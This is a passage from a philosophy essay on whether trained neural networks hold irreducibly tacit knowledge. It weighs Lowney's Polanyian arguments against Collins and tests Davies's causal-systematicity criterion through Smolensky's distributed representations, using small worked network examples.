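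Lowney later illustrated the point with a portrait of the American journalist Ida B. Wells, which an artist assembled from many small photographs. Viewers who study the individual photographs lose sight of Wells. But once they have recognised her, they can look back at these clues and say which photographs make up her lips and which her eyes.

Lowney thinks Collins leaves too little room between what people can state and what nobody could ever state. His scale runs from the ineffable, which nobody can make explicit, to the explicit. Between them he puts the explicable, which people can make completely explicit, and a large class of tacit knowledge that they can make explicit only "indirectly" or "inexhaustibly". For example, the formula for balancing on a bicycle makes that skill explicit only indirectly. Knowledge is inexhaustible if people can put more and more of it into words but never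 finish.

On Lowney's scale, Collins counts networks as explicable, while Lowney places them among the things that people can never finish making explicit. To justify that classification, Lowney has to show that there is something about how a network works that every account of it must leave out. It isn't enough that an account of a network doesn't do what the network does, since a correct account of digestion doesn't digest anything and nobody thinks it incomplete for that reason. It also isn't enough that there is always more to say, since people could go on describing a brick forever.

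### Machines under dual control

In *Life's Irreducible Structure*, published in *Science*, Polanyi (1968) observes that the materials of a machine obey the laws of physics and chemistry, but that these laws do not determine the shape of its parts, which the designer chooses. He calls the restrictions that a design places on natural processes "boundary conditions", a term from physics. A machine therefore works under dual control, with the laws of nature governing its materials and the principles of its design governing what those laws leave open.

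Polanyi gives several examples. Galileo chose the angle of the slope he rolled his balls down, and could not have derived it from the laws of mechanics. The chemistry of ink does not determine the order of the words on a page, and the words can carry a message only because chemistry would permit many other orders. He says the same of DNA, which could not carry information if chemical forces allowed its bases only one sequence.

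Levels of control can also build on one another. In speech, a vocabulary shapes sounds into words, grammar shapes words into sentences, and style and content shape sentences into a text. Nobody could derive the vocabulary from phonetics or the grammar from the vocabulary.

Polanyi sets two limits on the claim. The higher principles do not interfere with the laws of physics and chemistry, which hold in a machine as they do elsewhere. Also, a whole is not irreducible merely because it has a feature its parts lack. For example, the sun's parts are not spheres, but their gravitational attraction explains why the sun is one.

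When a machine breaks down, the forces of nature continue to act, but the machine no longer restricts them. Polanyi adds that a map of a machine's parts is meaningless until somebody guesses how the machine works and what it is for. Lowney likewise argues that nobody could tell from even a complete physical description of a steam engine whether it was working or broken.

This depends on what counts as telling. A complete physical description would include the crack in the boiler and the escaping steam, and an engineer could use it to predict that the piston won't move. It would not include the machine's purpose, that somebody wants the piston to move. The same crack would not be a fault if a museum had cut it for an exhibit. Similarly, the nine numbers of Network A don't include the fact that anyone wanted it to compute exclusive-or.

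A physical description also includes more than the laws of physics. Polanyi shows that the laws alone do not determine a machine's structure, but no reductionist has to think that they do. Astronomers cannot work out where Mars is from the law of gravitation alone, because they also need its position and velocity at some earlier time. Likewise, a physical explanation of an engine starts from the laws and the shapes of the parts. In a network, the wiring and weights are the boundary conditions, and the complete record contains all of them.

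An emergentist's best answer is that the measurements already depend on unstated knowledge of the design. A list of every atom in the engine does not mark the piston as more important than a patch of rust. Only someone who knows what engines do has a reason to treat the piston and cylinder as parts of one device and to ignore the rust.

This is a good point about explanation, but we can answer it by adding one fact to the record, that the engine is for pulling loads. Anyone can then find out by experiment that the engine pulls just as well without the rust and not at all without the piston.

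### Inputs as clues and outputs as wholes

In 2011 Lowney applied dual control to machines in general. He extended the argument to neural networks in a 2022 book chapter, and his 2026 paper is an abridged version of that chapter. He thinks Polanyi underestimated early neural network theory in *Personal Knowledge* (1958). As Bocharova recounts, Polanyi wrote there that a machine could play routine chess only as far as people could specify the rules, and that nobody could give it a skill they couldn't specify. Lowney believes Polanyi would now see strong similarities between tacit knowing and neural networks.

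Lowney compares a network's inputs to clues, its hidden layers to the clues that people cannot specify, and its output to the whole. For example, the sounds and experiences that go with the word "coffee" are inputs, and none of them is a symbol. The network combines them into something that works as the symbol COFFEE, and he argues that just adding up occurrences of the word would not produce that symbol. The network's layers build on one another, much as a martial artist learns a step and a punch and then combines them.

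The output of exclusive-or clearly does not come from adding up clues. Someone who knows only that the first input is on knows nothing about the answer, because the effect of that input depends entirely on the second. Still, the weights and thresholds of Network A explain all four answers. By Polanyi's own standard, this makes the output like the shape of the sun, which the sun's parts and their interactions explain. So a change of meaning between input and output is not enough to make a network irreducible.

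The comparison also lacks a network counterpart to human attention. Polanyi's reasons for thinking that people cannot fully specify clues concern two kinds of awareness, and he says that the direction from one to the other is necessarily conscious. Lowney does not think that present networks are conscious. Pianists disrupt their performance when they attend to their fingers, but an engineer can print out a hidden unit's activation without changing how the network runs.

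Lowney could answer that the disruption happens to the engineer, who reads "h1 = 1" and sees only a number, not what it contributes. But if she then thinks about the task, she can go back to h1 and say that it detects whether at least one input is on. She is like the viewer who has recognised Wells and can now pick out her lips.

A large network might be too complex for an investigator to explain, and Lowney sees this as a similarity to tacit knowing. But complexity comes in degrees, and better methods may overcome it. Lowney himself made this objection to Collins in 2011. He complained that Collins makes the social look inexplicable only because it is complex, so that scientific progress seems bound to explain it. The same objection applies to a network's hidden layers.

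A stronger version of Lowney's point rests on the concepts people have, rather than on quantity. People can say what a hidden unit does only if they have a concept that fits it. They already had the concept "at least one input is on", but training might produce units that respond to something for which nobody has a concept. Better measurement would then not be enough, because investigators would have to see a new pattern, and Polanyi thought that no set of rules could guarantee such a discovery. This would explain why no routine procedure for interpreting networks is sure to work. But people do form new concepts, and an explanation can exist even if no method is guaranteed to find it.

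### Rules that fit only roughly

Lowney also argues that neither high-level nor low-level descriptions fully capture a network. Rules and everyday concepts describe what it does only approximately and need refinement as exceptions turn up. Here he draws on the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky's idea of a shift in meaning between levels. Describing the network by its weights and activations instead misses what it is doing. He concludes that knowing facts about a skill can't completely capture knowing how to perform it.

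For the claim about rules he cites *Connecting Twenty-First Century Connectionism and Wittgenstein* (2020), which Lowney wrote with Simon Levy, William Meroney and Ross Gayler. Under the heading "Rule-Following without Rules", the paper discusses Raven's matrices, a kind of reasoning test in which a person sees a grid of figures with one missing and has to choose the figure that completes the pattern. For example, the number of shapes might increase from left to right while the type of shape changes from top to bottom.

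As Lowney uses the idea, a rule can describe what a system does, at least roughly, even though the system does not work by applying that rule. He compares it to a martial artist who learned with the help of explicit rules but does not strictly follow them in an artful performance. In a matrix puzzle, an observer might say that a system chose three triangles because the number goes up by one in each row. A conventional program could contain a list of such rules and test each against the grid. A system without such a list would have to get its answer another way, and the observer's rule would summarise its answers without describing how it reached them.

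This is a reason for caution about explanations that start from how a person would do the task, but it is a weaker argument for irreducibility. Network A does not contain or use the sentence "answer 1 when exactly one input is on", yet its thresholds fully explain why its answers fit it.

Network A also shows how a rule can fall short in the way Lowney describes, since exclusive-or is not defined for inputs of 0.4. But the weights determine the output for those inputs, and a short note can add what the weights leave out, namely that 1 stands for "true". If Lowney's two mismatches are to make a network irreducible, he has to show that the rule, the weights and such a note together still leave something out.

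He could say that putting them together takes judgement. Somebody has to decide that this unit detects "both", or that this deviation from the rule is an error and not part of the task, and they can't decide that just by following a list of rules. That seems right, and it is what Polanyi meant when he said that all explicit knowledge relies on tacit understanding. But the same is true of reading a bus timetable. Any explanation needs people to understand it, so this isn't a special fact about networks.

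### Does conditioning work from the bottom up?

Collins compared training a network to conditioning a dog and regarded both as mechanical. Lowney replies that conditioning is a constraint from above, closer to a goal than to an ordinary physical cause such as a push. Rewarding a response makes it more probable, but a dog that has learned to sit still must make a difficult decision when a rabbit runs by.

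He compares it to the way a system develops attractors, which are states it tends towards from many starting points. He also objects to picking out in hindsight the one chain of causes that led to success. A martial artist's body tries many movements while learning a technique, and sometimes suggests a new one. He thinks someone who reports only the final path leaves out the body's contribution.

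The simple correction rule for an output unit with two inputs shows what an attractor does and does not add. When both inputs and the right answer are 1, each pass removes one fifth of the error:

error after n passes = starting error × 0.8ⁿ

The error shrinks towards 0 whatever the starting weights. Weights that start at 0.4 and 0.1 end up close to 0.65 and 0.35, while weights that start at −0.2 and 0.2 end up close to 0.3 and 0.7. The output approaches 1 in both cases, even though the final weights differ.

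An output of 1 is therefore an attractor. But only the correction rule acts on the weights, and the attractor follows from that rule by simple arithmetic. Similarly, saying that training made a response more probable summarises what happens across many situations. Definite causes, such as a rabbit distracting the dog, can still determine what happens in each one.

Lowney could make a better argument. A record of either training run shows how that run produced an output close to 1, but the two records contain different numbers at every step. The obvious explanation for why both runs produced this output is that the trainer had set 1 as the right answer, and that both outputs would have gone to 0 if the trainer had set 0 instead. This explanation mentions the goal, and it also applies to starting weights that nobody has tried.

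So he is right that the goal explains something that a single causal history does not show, but this does not make the goal a different kind of cause. It entered the computer as a number that the program compared with the output. Like a dog's trainer, a network's trainers stand outside what they train and affect it by ordinary physical means.

His point about discarded movements is right about a network's history. The final weights do not reveal all the settings that training passed through, so someone who wants to know how the network learned also needs a record of the training. But engineers can keep that record, and how the network works now depends only on its final weights.

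### Running a network on a digital computer

Collins also regards networks as reducible because they run on digital computers. Lowney first replies that a working model can leave things out. A rock swinging on a string models the Earth's path around the sun only in some respects, and a network may likewise lack the more creative features of bodily skill. This is a reason to doubt that a network explains human skill, but it does not show that the network itself cannot be explained.

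Lowney replies that running the network on a digital computer adds a level of control and removes none. The same circuits could run a spreadsheet or a game, but the network restricts them to behaving as a network. In Polanyi's terms, it controls boundary conditions that the electronics leave open. Lowney adds that even if the network could be reduced to the computer, the computer would still be a machine and therefore under dual control.

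He is right that implementing a network digitally does not remove the extra level of structure. If engineers put Network A on a chip, h2 would still detect "both", and nobody could work out its threshold from the laws of electronics. But they could read the threshold from the chip's memory, which is part of its physical state, and that is enough for Collins's argument about copying. The extra level also does not change any step of the computation. An engineer who knew the circuits and the starting voltages, but had never heard of neural networks, could in principle calculate every output correctly.

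In a note to his 2011 review, Lowney acknowledged that Collins's claim about converting analogue strings to digital ones could count against Polanyi. If the conversion always works, the whole that people grasp in tacit knowing would be fully analysable into parts and rules. Lowney answered that this criticism, if legitimate, would also affect Collins's view of collective knowledge. That is a problem for Collins, who wants social knowledge to be an exception, but not for a reductionist who makes no exceptions.

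### Bocharova on trained weights

Bocharova asks whether Polanyi's objections to neural models apply to connectionist networks. On her account, he objected that such models only follow fixed rules. He also thought that people who concentrate on the machinery of the brain lose sight of the mind, just as they lose the meaning of a word when they concentrate on its sound.

She thinks that modern networks largely escape the objection about fixed rules. The learning procedure is a fixed rule, but programmers can use it for quite different tasks. What the network does after training depends mainly on its training examples, and no one prescribes its final weights.

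Bocharova then suggests that the trained weights may be a higher principle in Polanyi's sense, one that brings the network under dual control. Before training, the units respond at random. The trained weights restrict them to a pattern that lets the network complete tasks it could not complete with random weights.

One of her examples is a network trained to classify the sum of a sequence as odd or even, which for two binary digits is exclusive-or. After 17,999 rounds of training, it had not learned the general principle, but after one more round it gave the right answer every time. She explains that the learning procedure had been making small adjustments throughout, which hardly affected the output until they passed a critical threshold, although the change looks like the kind of sudden insight that Polanyi thought central to discovery.

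A single unit can do the same. Suppose its one input is always 1, its threshold is 0.5, and its weight starts at 0.3 and increases by 0.001 each round. The unit stays off for 200 rounds and comes on in the next. Observers who saw only the output would think that something new had happened in round 201, though the weight had grown by the same amount in every round. Sudden success is therefore poor evidence that a new principle is at work.

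Another difficulty with her suggestion about weights is that a network with random weights also gives a definite response to every input, so its weights restrict its units just as tightly as trained ones do. Physically, the two sets of weights are the same kind of thing. If only the trained set counts as a higher principle, that must be because it performs a task somebody cares about, or because of how it arose.

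Bocharova doesn't claim that such a network knows anything in Polanyi's full sense. Polanyi held that knowing requires a person who strives towards something not yet in view, and she finds no counterpart to this in connectionist theory. Training moves a network down a slope towards fewer errors. Polanyi used a similar image for a growing embryo, but he believed that a person chooses a direction rather than merely sliding. As in the argument about the broken steam engine, she also thinks that knowing the brain's mechanics can help explain why thinking goes wrong but cannot define what it is for thinking to succeed.

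### Sieves and networks

Collins wrote that networks are no more inexplicable than sieves. Lowney accepts the comparison but draws the opposite conclusion, because he follows Polanyi in holding that sieves are irreducible too. The laws of physics do not determine the size of the holes, and a torn sieve counts as broken only in relation to its job of sorting stones.

Both may be right, because a thing can be irreducible in Polanyi's sense and completely explicable in Collins's. We can explain a sieve completely, for example, by saying how it works and that it is for sorting stones. If the machine argument shows only that networks are as irreducible as sieves, it gives no reason to think that anything about them must remain tacit.

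It is also unclear how far this kind of irreducibility belongs to the machine itself. Polanyi distinguishes boundaries that matter for what they contain, such as a saucepan holding soup, from boundaries that matter for their effects, such as the structure of a machine. He concedes that people can sometimes turn one kind into the other by shifting their attention. He also says that geological formations have boundary conditions but are not under dual control. Suppose a bed of boulders in a stream catches large stones and lets small ones through. If a farmer starts using it to sort stones, it apparently comes under dual control, even though the boulders have not moved.

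The best emergentist answer is that a trained network differs from both the boulders and a sieve because training repeatedly adjusted its weights to reduce the error. The standard of success therefore shaped the network as it formed, and was not just applied by later users. In this respect a network resembles an organ, which Polanyi defined by how it preserves the life of the organism, regardless of anyone's interest in it.

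Lowney does not give this answer. He contrasts organisms, which have purposes of their own, with machines, whose purposes people give them. But the answer does identify something special about networks, and it makes "broken" more than a matter of a user's taste. By the standard that shaped it, a damaged network has failed if it no longer does what its training selected it to do.

But what it adds is a fact about the network's history. Suppose somebody typed in random numbers and happened to produce an exact copy of the trained weights. The copy was never trained, so by this standard it would have no function that it could fail to perform. It would still give the same answers as the original, and each hidden unit would respond to the same things. People can learn from the history what the network is for, but they can explain how it works without knowing the history.

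A defender of Polanyi might object that this undervalues higher-level descriptions, since nobody could design, repair or assess a large network by thinking about voltages. People do need such descriptions, but the physical causes of each output can still be complete. Polanyi's insistence that higher principles do not interfere with physical laws suggests he thought they were complete in machines.

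Polanyi made stronger claims about living things. He thought that an embryo's growth seems to require causes that nobody can specify in terms of physics and chemistry, and that consciousness goes beyond both physics and mechanism. These claims come close to strong emergence, but he did not make them about machines, and Lowney does not make them about present networks.

Lowney and Collins disagree less about machines than the word "irreducible" suggests. Lowney wrote in 2011 that people can explain bodily and machine-like processes, though not wholly in terms of the most basic physical elements, and that explanations of the whole can complement explanations of the parts. An explanation of Network A that includes its nine numbers, what each hidden unit detects and the fact that 1 stands for "true" is of this kind. Collins can accept it because he never required an explanation to use only the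 vocabulary of physics.

Lowney also wrote that such explanations always leave a tacit residue. For a network, this would have to be something about its workings that no account could include, however long it was and whatever concepts it used. He thinks we should look for it in the hidden layers, but he has not shown that it is there.

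## Davies's test of whether a network follows a rule

Collins and Lowney disagree about whether anyone could give a complete account of a trained network. Davies asks the narrower question of whether the causes inside the network are organised in the same way as a given set of rules. Researchers can investigate this by experiment.

### Fitting a rule and following it

Around 1970 the philosopher W. V. Quine raised a problem for Chomsky's claim that speakers know a grammar they cannot state. Quine distinguished behaviour that fits a rule from behaviour that the rule guides. Planets move in ways that fit Kepler's laws, but the laws do not guide them. A rule does guide someone who looks it up in a grammar book and applies it. Chomsky thought that rules also guide speakers who have never heard of them.

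Quine objected that two different grammars can allow exactly the same sentences. Whatever a speaker says, accepts or rejects then fits both. What could make it true that she follows one and not the other?

In *Connectionism, Modularity, and Tacit Knowledge* (1989), Davies looks to the causes of a speaker's behaviour to decide which of two equivalent grammars the speaker tacitly knows, rather than treating the choice as a matter of convenience for linguists. Those causes may be organised in a way that matches one grammar and not the other. The two exclusive-or networks give the same answers but differ in how the causes of those answers are organised.

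### A language of a hundred sentences

Davies takes his main example from the philosopher Gareth Evans, who imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates. Every sentence consists of one name and one predicate, so there are 100 sentences. For example, if "a" names John and "F" means "is bald", then "Fa" means that John is bald.

Someone could describe this language with a list of 100 axioms, each giving the meaning of one sentence. Someone else could use 20 axioms, one for each word, and combine them to work out what any sentence means:

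- "a" refers to John.
- "F" is true of whatever is bald.
- So "Fa" is true if and only if John is bald.

Each of the 20 word axioms, such as the one for "a", helps to derive the meanings of ten sentences. The word axioms and the list give the same 100 meanings, so a speaker who understands the whole language fits both.

Suppose engineers build two machines to translate this language into English. The list machine has 100 cards, each with one sentence and its translation. The word machine has 20 entries and a device that combines two of them. Both translate every sentence correctly. If an engineer changes the word machine's entry for "a" from "John" to "Jim", ten translations change. To get the same result from the list machine, she would have to rewrite ten cards, because each card affects only one translation.

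Nobody can open up a human speaker and change an entry, as they could with a machine, so Evans suggested looking at how people learn and lose parts of the language. Ten well-chosen sentences can include every word once. A learner who worked out what each word contributed could then understand the other 90 without further teaching, while a learner who memorised whole sentences could not. If a brain injury destroyed someone's understanding of all ten sentences containing "a" and left the rest intact, this would suggest that understanding those ten had depended on a single state.

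Such evidence can mislead. Suppose the list machine keeps its cards in ten drawers, one for each name. If the drawer for "a" jams, the machine loses exactly the ten sentences that the word machine would lose if its entry for "a" were missing. But no single change to the drawer would put "Jim" on all ten cards. An investigator therefore needs to try several kinds of change, because damage alone may not be enough.

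### One cause for every case

Davies's criterion for tacit knowledge of a theory is that the causes of a system's outputs mirror the structure of the theory's derivations. When many derivations use the same axiom, a single state of the system must help cause all the corresponding outputs. He calls a process causally systematic when the same internal cause operates in every case that falls under a rule.

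This answers Quine. The word machine tacitly knows the 20 axioms, because it uses its entry for "a" whenever it translates a sentence containing "a". The list machine, whose rules each cover a single sentence, tacitly knows the 100 axioms.

The criterion does not require the system to contain a statement of the rule. Many pipe organs have a mechanism called an octave coupler, which makes each key also sound the note an octave higher. An organ builder could get the same effect by connecting each key separately to a second pipe. The coupler is a single cause of the effect for all the keys, while each separate connection causes it for only one. Neither instrument contains a statement of the rule.

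The system also does not need concepts of the things the rule mentions. The word machine has no concept of reference, and most English speakers could not define a predicate. So a system can quite easily have tacit knowledge in Davies's sense without understanding anything about rules.

The criterion also constrains the states the process works on. If one mechanism deals with all the sentences containing "a", those sentences must share some feature that triggers it. On paper, this could be the shape of the letter. Inside a system, it has to be a property that the ten internal states share, that correlates with their containing "a", and that determines what they cause. Davies calls such a property syntactic, and his argument about networks depends on whether their internal states have such properties.

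### Smolensky's levels

Davies's picture of networks draws on Smolensky's *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988), which describes thinking at three levels. The conceptual level contains the concepts people consciously use for a task, such as "coffee" or "the past tense of go". The neural level contains neurons and synapses. The subconceptual level, between these two, contains a network's units and weights.

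Smolensky also distinguishes conscious rule-following from intuition, which he takes to include perception, fluent speech and practically every other skilled performance. Older models in cognitive science treated intuition as the unconscious use of rules, stated in roughly the concepts that people use consciously. Smolensky proposes instead that intuition works like a network with distributed representations of concepts. He suggests that a complete, formal and precise account of such a process generally exists only at the subconceptual level, and that descriptions in everyday concepts will be incomplete, vague or only approximately true.

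Descriptions at the two levels are also about different things. In Rumelhart and McClelland's past-tense network, the task concerns words like "go" and "went", but the units stand for features such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness". Smolensky compares this to the way physicists explain heat by the motion of molecules, which are not hot. In his view, symbolic models approximate networks as classical mechanics approximates quantum mechanics.

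He made two changes to the older models at once, by giving up symbols and by giving up everyday content. Davies treats symbols and content as separate issues, which allows four combinations:

| | Content from everyday concepts | Finer or unfamiliar content |
|---|---|---|
| **Symbols** | A program with rules about whole words | A program with rules about phonetic features |
| **No symbols** | A network with one unit for each word | A network with a distributed representation of phonetic features |

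A program with rules about phonetic features shows why it helps to separate unfamiliar content from a lack of symbols. English speakers form the plural of "cat" with an "s" sound and the plural of "dog" with a "z" sound, depending on whether the noun's last consonant uses the vocal cords. Few speakers have a concept of this difference, but a program could test for it with a single subroutine that handled thousands of nouns, and the program would be perfectly systematic. So when a network fails Davies's test, it must be because it lacks symbols, or at least properties that function as symbols do, and not because the content of its units is unfamiliar.

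### Coffee in a cup, in a can and on a tree

Smolensky uses a suggestion from Zenon Pylyshyn, a critic of connectionism, to explain how a network can represent something without a fixed symbol for it. Subtracting the pattern for a cup without coffee from the pattern for a cup with coffee gives the network's representation of coffee. Smolensky does this with features such as a burnt odour and brown liquid touching porcelain. He admits that a real network's features would be finer.

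With five features, each either 1 or 0, the subtraction is

(1, 1, 1, 1, 0) − (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) = (0, 1, 1, 1, 0)

Smolensky points out that one could equally well start with a can or a tree. The table gives possible results of subtracting an empty can from a can of roasted beans, and a tree without coffee from a coffee tree.

| Feature | Cup with coffee | Cup without coffee | Coffee in a cup | Coffee in a can | Coffee on a tree |
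|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Container with a handle | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Burnt smell | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Hot brown liquid | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Brown liquid touching porcelain | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Oval seeds | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Coffee in a can shares a burnt smell with coffee in a cup and oval seeds with coffee on a tree, but coffee in a cup and coffee on a tree have no active feature in common. Smolensky calls this kind of similarity a family resemblance. Cup and coffee also can't be cleanly separated, because the feature "brown liquid touching porcelain" belongs to the two together.

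In a conventional program, the symbol for coffee is the same in all three contexts, and the context consists of the symbols around it. In a network like this one, the context changes the pattern for coffee itself. Smolensky thinks the patterns are usually similar enough to have similar effects, so that the network behaves almost as if it had a single symbol.

To see what "almost" means, suppose a later unit comes on when its input is above 0.5, and has a connection of weight 1 from each of "burnt smell", "hot brown liquid" and "oval seeds". Its input is 2 for the cup, 2 for the can and 1 for the tree, so it comes on for all three. Cutting the connection from "oval seeds" changes the inputs to 2, 1 and 0, so the unit misses only the tree. Cutting the connection from "burnt smell" instead makes all three inputs 1, so the unit still comes on for all of them. Neither connection causes the network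 to handle coffee correctly in general, even though a rule about coffee would have predicted every output of the undamaged unit.

But the later unit comes on for coffee in every context. If the rest of the network received its information about coffee only from that unit, the unit would be a common cause of everything the network then did with coffee. A network with such a unit could be systematic from that unit onward. Smolensky hypothesizes that networks for intuitive tasks don't generally have units like this. In his article he sets out the hypothesis and its consequences but doesn't try to prove that it is true of people. Finding out whether it is true of a trained network requires looking inside the network.

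### Ohm's law without a cause of its own

Smolensky's most detailed example is a network that he and Mary Riley built to answer questions about a simple electrical circuit, such as what happens to the voltages when a resistance goes up. They built in its expertise by hand, so it is not evidence about what training produces, but it shows clearly how a network can obey a law without having one part dedicated to it.

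One set of units represents whether the current, the resistance and the voltages have gone up, gone down or stayed the same. Smolensky calls the units in another set knowledge atoms, and each corresponds to a combination of changes that physics allows. Ohm's law, for example, is that voltage equals current times resistance. For one resistor, it allows 13 of the 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations of changes, such as resistance up, current down and voltage the same. The network's knowledge of Ohm's law is distributed over many such atoms.

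Each connection acts as a soft constraint that the others can override. When the network receives a question, its units change values hundreds of times as it settles into a state that best satisfies the constraints. If the question has one right answer and the network has unlimited time, it is certain to find that answer. Smolensky comments that "it's as though the model had those laws written down inside it".

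Outside these conditions, the law is a worse guide to what the network does. If someone says only that the resistance rose and the current fell, the voltage could have risen, fallen or stayed the same, and the network settles on one of these. Given contradictory information, such as that the current rose while the resistance and voltage stayed the same, it violates as few constraints as it can. With too little time, it is more likely to make mistakes.

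Smolensky uses the linguists' terms competence and performance. The laws of circuits describe the network's competence, which is what it does under ideal conditions. Only the units and connections exactly explain its performance, which is what it actually does.

By Davies's criterion, the network does not strictly have tacit knowledge of Ohm's law, because its causal structure does not mirror the law, even though its competence matches it. Removing the atom for "resistance up, current down, voltage the same" would interfere with answers to questions that depend on that combination and might leave others unaffected. No single state could be removed to take away Ohm's law and nothing else, in the way that removing the entry for "a" takes away one name.

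### From resemblance to approximate rules

Davies's general argument about networks starts from the claim that tacit knowledge of a rule requires a single cause at work in all the cases that fall under the rule. Those cases must share some property that triggers the cause. But in networks of the kind Smolensky describes, the states that represent the same thing in different contexts only resemble each other. Strictly, then, there is no common property to trigger a common cause, and it is only approximately true that the network tacitly knows the rule.

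Davies also expresses this in terms of modularity. Evans's 20 axioms are modular because one can revise the axiom for "a" without changing the other 19, and the word machine is modular in the same way. In a network with distributed representations, the same weights contribute to many outputs, so changing those that matter for "a" is likely to affect other names too. Networks depart from modularity at the level of units and weights, which Davies places between the level at which psychologists describe processing and the brain's physiology.

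In Smolensky's account of how children learn "went", the same thing happens to a network's weights. A young child who knows mostly irregular verbs says "went" correctly, later says "goed" for a while, and then returns to "went". If the child had stored the rule that the past tense of "go" is "went", it would be odd to lose it by learning other verbs. In a network, the connections that produce "went" act together with all the others, so after the network learns many regular verbs, strong connections push towards "-ed" and the old ones are no longer enough to produce "went". A given weight's contribution to "went" therefore depends on which other verbs the network has learned.

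How approximate is "approximately true"? In the case of Evans's language, one can split the pattern for a name into two parts:

pattern for "a" = part common to all ten sentences + part that varies with the predicate

If the varying part made no difference to anything the network did, the network would be systematic with respect to "a". Suppose instead that it makes a small difference, so that the unit for "John" receives an input of 1.0 in "Fa" and 0.8 in "Ga". With a threshold of 0.5, the unit turns on both times, and the output is the same. But if damage lowers both inputs by 0.4, the unit still turns on for "Fa", at 0.6, but not for "Ga", at 0.4.

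An investigator could turn this into a rough measure. Suppose that changing one group of connections alters nine of the ten sentences with "a" and only two of the other 90. Then the 20 axioms describe that part of the network well. If the change instead alters four of the ten and 36 of the other 90, it affects 40 per cent of both sets of sentences, which would be no evidence of a separate cause for the name "a".

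Davies concludes that if some human thinking is strictly systematic, networks of this kind cannot fully explain it. In *Concepts, Connectionism, and the Language of Thought*, he argues that our ordinary idea of ourselves as thinkers, who have concepts and draw inferences, gives a reason to accept a language of thought, the hypothesis that thinking operates on internal symbols structured like sentences. He takes connectionism to be opposed to such a language, so connectionism at least appears to conflict with our view of ourselves. One way to resolve the conflict would be to conclude that we are not thinkers in the ordinary sense.

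Schröder (1998), in *Knowledge of Rules, Causal Systematicity, and the Language of Thought*, objects that Davies begs the question when he argues that thought is causally systematic. He also thinks that Davies's notion of a syntactic property is too weak to get from causal systematicity, which requires the states to share something, to a language of thought, which requires more. Suppose somebody prints all ten sentences about John on blue paper. The colour could set off one mechanism for all of them, but it is not a word and does not combine with other words.

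### Distributed but systematic

Davies's conclusion does not apply to every network with distributed representations, because a representation can be distributed without depending on context. Suppose that a network codes the name in a sentence as a number n and the predicate as a number p, and stores them in two units like this:

u1 = n + p

u2 = n − p

Neither unit stands for the name or the predicate alone, but half of u1 plus half of u2 always equals n. A later unit with a weight of ½ from each therefore receives the same input for "a" in all ten sentences, and any part of the network that relied on that unit would treat "a" systematically.

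This network is linear, so each unit passes on the weighted sum of its inputs. Smolensky himself notes that in purely linear networks, the laws for whole patterns have the same form as the laws for units. Linear networks can't do very much, and most interesting networks also put the sum through a nonlinear function.

For example, suppose that a unit gives 0 whenever its total is negative. If n is 1 and p is 0.5, the units hold 1.5 and 0.5, and the later unit still receives the correct value, 1. If p is 2 instead, the units hold 3 and 0, and the later unit receives 1.5. This network treats the name "a" exactly the same way whenever p is no more than 1, and goes wrong when p is larger. So a network may follow a rule strictly in one range of cases and approximately in another.

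Jerry Fodor and Pylyshyn challenged connectionists to explain why people who can think one thought, such as that John loves Mary, can also think related ones, such as that Mary loves John. According to Aydede's *Language of Thought*, Smolensky and others responded with more capable networks, which were meant to combine representations syntactically and process them in ways sensitive to that syntax, without being conventional symbolic systems. If they succeeded, Davies's opposition between networks and syntax is too simple.

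Such models may not really be an alternative to a language of thought. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* rejects Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument but defends their conclusion against networks that critics had offered as counterexamples. This dispute has limited bearing on Davies's criterion, which depends on whether one cause is at work in every case, whether or not people call the result connectionist.

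### Neither Collins's view nor Lowney's

Davies concludes that rules describe networks only approximately, but he does not defend irreducible tacitness. When a network only approximately has tacit knowledge in his sense, the causes of its behavior do not neatly match a set of rules, though people may still be able to describe those causes completely.

Davies uses "tacit knowledge" in almost the opposite way to Polanyi. On Davies's account, the word machine has exact tacit knowledge of Evans's 20 axioms, while a distributed network that gives the same translations may have only approximate tacit knowledge of them. Polanyi's readers might expect a network to have more tacit knowledge than a conventional program, because nobody wrote its rules down.

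Collins can accept all of this, because an explanation in terms of weights is still an explanation even if no simple rule matches it. But Davies's test does not show that Collins is right. If a network failed the test for every rule anyone has thought of, that would not show whether people could come to understand it in some other way.

Lowney relies on Smolensky's shift in meaning between levels, which gives some support to his claim that rules only roughly fit a network. However, Smolensky also holds that there is a complete and precise account at the lower level, and Davies's argument requires only that account.

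### Distributed networks and look-up tables

Schröder's main objection is that Davies's criterion puts distributed networks in the same class as look-up tables, which seems wrong because the two work so differently. The list machine has no single cause for "a" because it has a separate card for each sentence. A distributed network may also lack one, but for the opposite reason, since much the same weights help to produce all its outputs. By Davies's criterion, then, neither strictly has tacit knowledge of the 20 axioms.

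The list machine can do nothing with a sentence for which it has no card, whereas a trained network often gives a sensible answer to an input it wasn't trained on, as the past-tense network did with many new verbs. Even the circuit network, whose knowledge atoms look rather like entries in a table, responds reasonably to contradictory information that no entry covers.

Schröder therefore proposes a modified version of causal systematicity, which he connects with the idea that one physical basis can underlie several dispositions. For example, metals conduct both heat and electricity well, largely because of their free electrons. Similarly, a single set of weights could underlie both a disposition to treat "a" correctly and a disposition to treat "b" correctly. The list machine has no single basis for many sentences, so the modified version can distinguish it from the network.

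But if the whole set of weights counts as the basis, Quine's problem may come back. The same weights underlie 20 dispositions, one for each word, and also 100 dispositions, one for each sentence. We would need a further reason to say that the network follows the rules for words and not the list of sentences. Davies's stricter criterion supplied one, because it requires a cause that the ten sentences with "a" share and the other sentences do not.

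Schröder also distinguishes between a rule's being psychologically real and its having causal effects by itself. On his view, an implicit rule might be real even if no separate cause corresponds to it. Ohm's law could then be a real feature of the circuit network's organisation, even though no particular unit makes the network follow it.

It seems clearer to keep Davies's criterion as a test for separate causes and also ask how a system handles new cases. A look-up table and a distributed network can both lack a separate cause for "a" and still differ in how they handle new cases. "Following a rule" then no longer names a single property, though the examples suggest that it never did.

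### What approximate rules can explain

Clark (1990), in *Connectionism, competence, and explanation*, gives a reason to think that a rule can help explain a network even if it does not correspond to any one cause in it. A competence theory, he points out, can describe the abstract structure of a solution as well as which answers a system gives. It can therefore pick out a class of processes that share this structure but work differently in detail. What these processes have in common can then play a part in psychological explanations.

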